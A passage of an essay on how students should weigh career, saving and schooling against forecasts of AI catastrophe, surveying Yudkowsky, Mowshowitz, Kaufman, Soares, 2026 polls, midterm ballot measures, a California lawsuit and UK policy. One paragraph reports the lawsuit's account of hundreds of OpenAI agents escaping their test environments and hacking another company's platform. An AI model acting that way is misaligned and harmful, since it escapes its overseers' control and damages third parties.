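Only a far greater danger would rule out long sacrifices altogether. Suppose she would hate ten years of training, but the fifty years after it would be better as a result. With no danger from AI, the training is worthwhile if each later year improves by at least a fifth of what she loses in each training year. A single 10% danger hardly changes that figure, and a single 50% danger raises it to about three-tenths. Under the steady danger, she would get, on average, about seven years of training and seven of reward, so each later year would have to improve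 by about as much as she loses in a training year.

A four-year degree that she finds tolerable is worth finishing even then. She has about a 76% chance of living to graduate. If she does, she still has about fourteen more years on average, because the yearly risk stays the same as she gets older.

The years since the interview are weak evidence about which forecast is right, because someone who believed in the steady danger in March 2023 would have given humanity a 77% chance of surviving to December 2026.

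### The cost of planning for the wrong future

Someone who plans for a short life and gets a long one may reach thirty with no qualifications, no savings and poor health. The savings are the easiest to make up. If she skips saving $2,000 a year through her twenties, and investments grow 5% a year faster than prices, she will have nearly $140,000 less at sixty-five. She could close that gap by saving about $1,500 a year more from thirty onwards, which most people with a steady job could manage. The damage from neglecting her health for ten years may be impossible to undo, and going back to school at thirty is harder than staying at eighteen.

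Someone who plans for a long life and gets a short one loses whatever she postponed. But she can limit that loss by choosing work she likes and not putting off the things she most wants to do. Exercise, friendship and interesting study are worthwhile whether life is long or short, so planning for one conflicts with planning for the other less often than the opening line of Yudkowsky's answer suggests.

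Mowshowitz expects doom, though less confidently than Yudkowsky, and still advises people to live a normal life. He thinks living as if there were no tomorrow is fun for a week or a month and then feels empty. Even the shortest timelines he had seen were long enough for people to face the consequences of debts and neglected plans. He also warns that people find it hard to admit they were wrong if being wrong would ruin them. This is a serious problem for anyone following Yudkowsky's advice, which depends on noticing mistakes in the forecast.

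Jeff Kaufman, another blogger who expects AI to change the world, writes in *Personal AI Planning* that he is raising his children for what is essentially the world of the recent past. He reasons that his choices about saving and parenting will hardly matter if AI makes everyone rich or kills everyone. They matter most if AI turns out to be no bigger a change than the internet, so he plans for that. Yudkowsky similarly suggested preparing for the cases where he is wrong, but Kaufman applies this idea to the ordinary future that Yudkowsky barely discussed.

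Kaufman's reasoning works well for savings, which are of no use to someone who has died. It works less well for happiness, because the years before a catastrophe are worth something even if the catastrophe comes. A parent who made a child miserable for the sake of a distant career would be sacrificing some of the child's happiness whether or not the child lived to have that career.

Being ready to help also takes a long time. A student needs years of physics or computer science before moving into interpretability, and Mowshowitz advises people to stay sane, healthy and solvent in case they get a chance to make a difference later. Anyone who drops out because the future looks short is therefore ignoring the second half of Yudkowsky's answer.

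Mowshowitz would not hide the danger from his children, but he thinks it is unhelpful to tell a child that "you may not get to grow up". He is more willing to be blunt with someone who asks. Fridman did ask, so Yudkowsky had good reason to answer honestly, but a parent has much less reason to tell an eight-year-old the same thing.

### Who has stopped saving?

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, has acted on his forecast that humanity may not have long. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares still has the 401(k), a tax-favoured American retirement account, that he opened while working at Google, but no longer pays into it. When a podcast host asked in October 2026 whether he saw more than a 50% chance that humans won't be around in ten years, he answered, "More than 50% that we don't have a decade". He added that he does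 everything he can to prevent this and doesn't think it is inevitable.

Soares loses nothing by not saving if he is right about the next ten years, but if he is wrong, he will have missed a decade of contributions and their growth, though he will have had the money to spend. A student shouldn't simply copy him, because Soares already has a career and an old account to fall back on.

The advice may have a precedent. Mowshowitz repeats a story that staff at the RAND Corporation, who planned American nuclear strategy, did not pay into their retirement accounts because they didn't expect to live long enough to need them. If the story is true, they guessed wrong, but that alone doesn't show that they made a bad decision, since the Cold War came close to nuclear war more than once.

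Some AI researchers have made the same choice as Soares. In *No-one in my org puts money in their pension* (2024), the blogger Tobes recalls meeting an alignment researcher at a London party in 2022. The man was cheerful, but said nobody at his workplace paid more than the minimum into a pension, despite the government's incentives, because they all doubted they would need it. Tobes spent the next few weeks wondering whether to save less himself. By February 2023 he felt a vague sense of doom most mornings, though he thought the winter, his anxious temperament and his lack of secure funding might also have contributed.

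Tobes also describes an AI governance event he organised in June 2023, with an audience of about seventy. As they arrived, people put notes on a chart to show when they expected human-level AI and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. The largest group expected it in about twenty years, with around a 25% chance of catastrophe, and the next largest expected it in about seven years, with around a 75% chance. If we treat each forecast as a single risk of extinction on that date, someone who would otherwise live another sixty years would have about fifty years left on average under the first forecast and about twenty under the second. People who all took the danger seriously enough to attend would therefore give a student very different advice.

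The post reappeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for people trying to do as much good as they can, as *No one in my org puts money in their pension*. Several commenters there said that they still paid in. One pointed out that savers can often withdraw some of the money in American retirement accounts early, and can empty an account in an emergency if they pay the tax. The accounts also offer some protection from creditors. Mowshowitz puts the cost of emptying one early at 10% of the money plus the tax due, so a saver who changes her mind about the future can recover most of what she put in.

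In February 2024, another commenter regretted every pension contribution, because that week's new models had made a late arrival of powerful AI seem less likely. The timing of AI is the right part of the forecast to consider, since a pension is worth having only if you live long enough to draw it. But nearly three years later, the commenter could still need the money.

*How much money should we be saving for retirement*, a draft post on the same forum, suggests estimating the chance that transformative AI (AI that upends society for better or worse) will not arrive before you retire, and saving that percentage of what you would normally save. If that chance is 50%, you would save half as much.

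The post's writer suspected that the rule sets savings slightly too low, and a simple model supports this. Suppose you divide your money between now and retirement and value both periods equally. Suppose also, as economists often do, that doubling your spending always adds the same satisfaction. If you are sure to reach retirement, you save half. If your odds of reaching it are even, you save a third, which is two-thirds of the normal amount. This is more than the rule suggests because you would badly miss the money if you did reach retirement.

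A lower risk of extinction justifies only a small change of plans. In 2023 a parent who had begun to fear that his children would not grow up asked for advice on the blog Astral Codex Ten. One reader, who put the risk of extinction at around 10%, advised him not to borrow heavily, but to choose a dream holiday over another $10,000 in retirement savings. At 10%, that money is still worth nine-tenths of what it would be without the risk, so the risk should change the decision only if the two options were already close. The holiday may still be a good idea, but mostly for reasons unrelated to AI.

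Saving can also help in the present. In a discussion called *Rational retirement plans*, one participant said he would save mainly because it gave him a sense of normality, which may matter more to a worried teenager than the pension.

### A strike from school

Nikola Jurkovic (2026) suggests that students protest now. In *What I might do if I were a high-schooler in 2027*, he imagines starting an indefinite school strike outside a government building to demand a pause in AI development. His sign would read, "Superhuman AI is coming, so what am I learning for?" To show that he was serious, he would hand out leaflets, talk to passers-by and stay off video games while on strike.

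Yudkowsky argues that education is pointless whether AI kills everyone or takes every job. He leaves out the possibility that AI does neither for a long time, though he seems aware of it, since he tells students to consider the effect on their schooling "because timelines might be long after all". He would talk to his parents first, and he suggests timed walkouts for anyone who can't manage an indefinite strike. He also describes the whole plan as only the first thing that came to mind.

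The walkout seems the better choice for most students. They miss a few lessons, and if nothing comes of it they can still take their exams. In an indefinite strike they miss more school each week, and the case for doing so depends much more on the timeline being short. On Yudkowsky's view, either protest would help only if it contributed to a real shutdown, which no single school could bring about.

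### Has the outcry come?

In one respect, events have gone better than Yudkowsky expected, because most Americans now think AI is moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago. In the poll, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans), while only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

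Those answers fall well short of support for a shutdown, which the poll did not ask about. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about half of adults also gave high priority to promoting innovation. Many people worry mainly about work. Ortutay and Sanders interviewed a truck driver in Minnesota whose main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Someone like him might be satisfied with protection for drivers, even if companies kept training larger models.

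Voters also acted on their concerns in the November 2026 midterm elections. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres went against the industry, and cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. However, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) argues that AI did not decide how people voted outside some local contests. The poll result and Hashim's argument can both be true, since a voter may care a great deal about an issue and still support the party she would have chosen anyway.

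The ballot measures come closer than the poll to what Yudkowsky wanted, because they affect the buildings that house GPU clusters. Hashim quotes Goldman Sachs's warning that short-term bans could affect about 45% of the planned expansion of American data centres. But blocking an expansion leaves existing clusters running, and a company that can't build in one town can try another. Revell (2026), in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*, reports that analysts still expected heavy spending on AI in 2027, and that President Trump can veto any federal law. Trump opposes slowing down because he fears China would gain an advantage.

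Campaigners also have far more money than they did when Yudkowsky complained that nobody had made a serious effort. Gage counts $44.4 million in election spending by groups that favour AI safety or oppose the industry on populist grounds, compared with $27.9 million by the industry's allies. That money went into election campaigns, though, and did not solve any of the technical problems.

The demand most like Yudkowsky's came in a lawsuit that four advocacy groups filed in San Francisco on 12 November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the groups want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies on a California law against unfair business practices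 and emphasizes the companies' own warnings. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as putting the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. It also describes an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their test environments and hacked another company's platform.

Even if the groups win everything they ask for, the order would bind only those five companies. It would not stop a Chinese laboratory, and existing models could stay in use. A California court can't order the worldwide halt that Yudkowsky wanted. So far the groups have only filed a claim, and the companies can fight it for years.

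On 30 November, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he wants people to be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers to be open about the risks, independent experts to check their work, and the public to be confident that AI is being used for good. He didn't ask companies to stop training models.

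Burnham hopes the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, will sign an agreement at a summit in November 2027, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). At the table's steady level of danger, the risk during the wait alone would be more than 6%. Trump has also dismissed the need for international guardrails, and an agreement without the United States would leave out most of the companies in the California lawsuit.

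Yudkowsky seems to have underestimated how widely people would turn against the pace of AI, but so far he has been right that their opposition would not produce a shutdown. Still, the change makes his advice to be ready more practical than it was in 2023. Britain's plan needs people who can test models and check what developers tell them, and a lawsuit like the one in California needs lawyers who understand the technology. A seventeen-year-old who heard the interview when it came out is now twenty or twenty-one. She may soon be qualified for some of this work if she stayed in education, but she will find it much harder to help if she left because the future looked too short.
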